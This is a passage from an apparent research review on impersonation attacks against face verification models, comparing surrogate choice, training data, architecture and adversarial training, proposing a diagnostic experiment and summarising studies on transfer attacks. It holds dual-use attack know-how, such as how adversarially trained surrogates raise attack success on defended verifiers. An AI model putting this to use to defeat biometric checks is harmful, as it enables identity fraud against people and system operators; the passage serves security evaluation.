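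- The prototype designed for a higher threshold learned from MS1MV3, just as the generator did, yet it accepted only 2.5% to 15.5% of the faces made with its scores, although its unknown TAR makes this weaker evidence.

CASIA-WebFace is fairly small, with about half a million photographs, but its size is probably not the main reason for the low TARs. McNeely-White and colleagues tested two undefended models trained on it and measured TARs of 83% and 89% at a FAR of 0.1%. Their test set was harder than LFW, although it sometimes combined several images of a person, which makes matching easier.

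The evidence on architecture is less clear. Tong and colleagues concluded that knowing a target's architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data. Their sticker attack on FaceNet succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the architecture, and 1% when the attacker knew only the training photographs. But they built each model by fine-tuning a public network, so an attacker with the right architecture probably also had the same pretrained weights. The advantage they attributed to architecture may therefore have come from the pretraining. In any case, the surrogate's architecture should have favoured attacks on the adversarially trained models, not on the certified one.

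### An experiment that would decide

An evaluator could tell several of these explanations apart without running another attack. The test needs a fixed set of 100 faces and two photographs of each of several hundred other people. The surrogate and the defended model each score every photograph against the 100 faces, and the evaluator compares the two models' rankings of the faces for each photograph. The evaluator also checks whether the defended model ranks the faces in the same order for both photographs of a person.

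| Explanation | Do the surrogate and the defended model agree? | Does the defended model agree with itself across two photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a different scale | Yes | Yes |
| Different arrangement of faces | No | Yes |
| Poor discrimination | No | No |

If the arrangement differs, adversarial training or the training photographs could be responsible. To tell which, the evaluator would train one architecture four times, with and without adversarial training on each of CASIA-WebFace and MS1MV3. The likely cause would be the photographs if only the two models trained on MS1MV3 matched the surrogate's arrangement, or adversarial training if only the two ordinarily trained models did. The evaluator would then run the transfer and score-query attacks on all four models, at equal TARs and at the strict threshold, to measure how much the difference in arrangement affects impersonation.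 Two more models with the 1-Lipschitz condition would extend the comparison to certificates.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, used a design of this kind on detectors of AI-manipulated faces. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images, so they could estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Under one attack, sharing an architecture had the largest effect, raising the ASR by 22 percentage points. Under another, shared pretraining and shared training images had the largest effects, at 21 and 19 points. The attacks were attempts to pass off a fake as real within a budget of 8/255, so the effect sizes may not apply to impersonation, but the difference between the attacks is a good reason to include both kinds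 in the experiment on faces.

Mamede and colleagues' results also show how much the attack success rate can depend on which surrogate is used. Averaged over surrogates, the rate was 7.2% for one attack and 19.5% for the other. It was 64.5% when they counted an image as successful if any eligible combination of surrogate and attack worked, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. Kim and colleagues used only one surrogate against the defended verifiers.

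### Attacks made on hardened surrogates

That surrogate was undefended. If adversarially trained models arrange faces differently from ordinary models but similarly to one another, an attacker would do better with an adversarially trained surrogate. Experiments on image classifiers mostly support this for adversarially trained targets, but the results for ordinary targets conflict.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that classifiers trained to resist very small changes made better surrogates than ordinary or highly robust ones. The attacks pushed an image's internal representation towards a chosen target's, much as impersonation does, and they transferred to networks with quite different architectures.

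*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains this as a trade-off between two properties of the surrogate, smoothness and gradient similarity. In a smooth model, the effect of a pixel change varies little between nearby images, so an attack relies less on accidental details of that model. Gradient similarity is the extent to which the same pixel changes do damage in both the surrogate and the target. Adversarial training makes a model smoother but can reduce gradient similarity, and the paper hypothesizes that this happens because the altered training images no longer resemble natural ones. Mild adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother without reducing similarity much. The same mechanism may partly explain why the attack by Zhou, Yin and colleagues on adversarially trained face models became much stronger when they made the surrogate harder to fool during the search.

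Gradient similarity also depends on the target, so the best surrogate for an undefended model may be a poor one for a defended model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 classifiers and found that attacks worked best when surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, the undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 25 to 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate, depending on the dataset. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate did better than the undefended ones, but only by 2 to 5 points. The defended surrogate's degree of robustness made little difference.

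Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, measured a much larger effect. Adversarially trained targets classified 48.1% of altered images correctly when the attack used ordinary surrogates, but only 13.2% when it used adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained surrogates were also more effective against ordinary targets, reducing their accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite. The perturbation budget may explain some of the disagreement, since Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 colour steps and Fenaux and colleagues only 4 on the same kind of photographs.

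In both studies, adversarially trained targets were more vulnerable to attacks made on surrogates that were also adversarially trained. Both tested pixel changes that only had to cause some error, so the size of the effect for synthesised faces is unknown. If the effect is in the same direction for synthesised faces, a better-matched surrogate would raise the transfer ASRs of 0.15% to 12.2% that Kim and colleagues measured on the adversarially trained verifiers.
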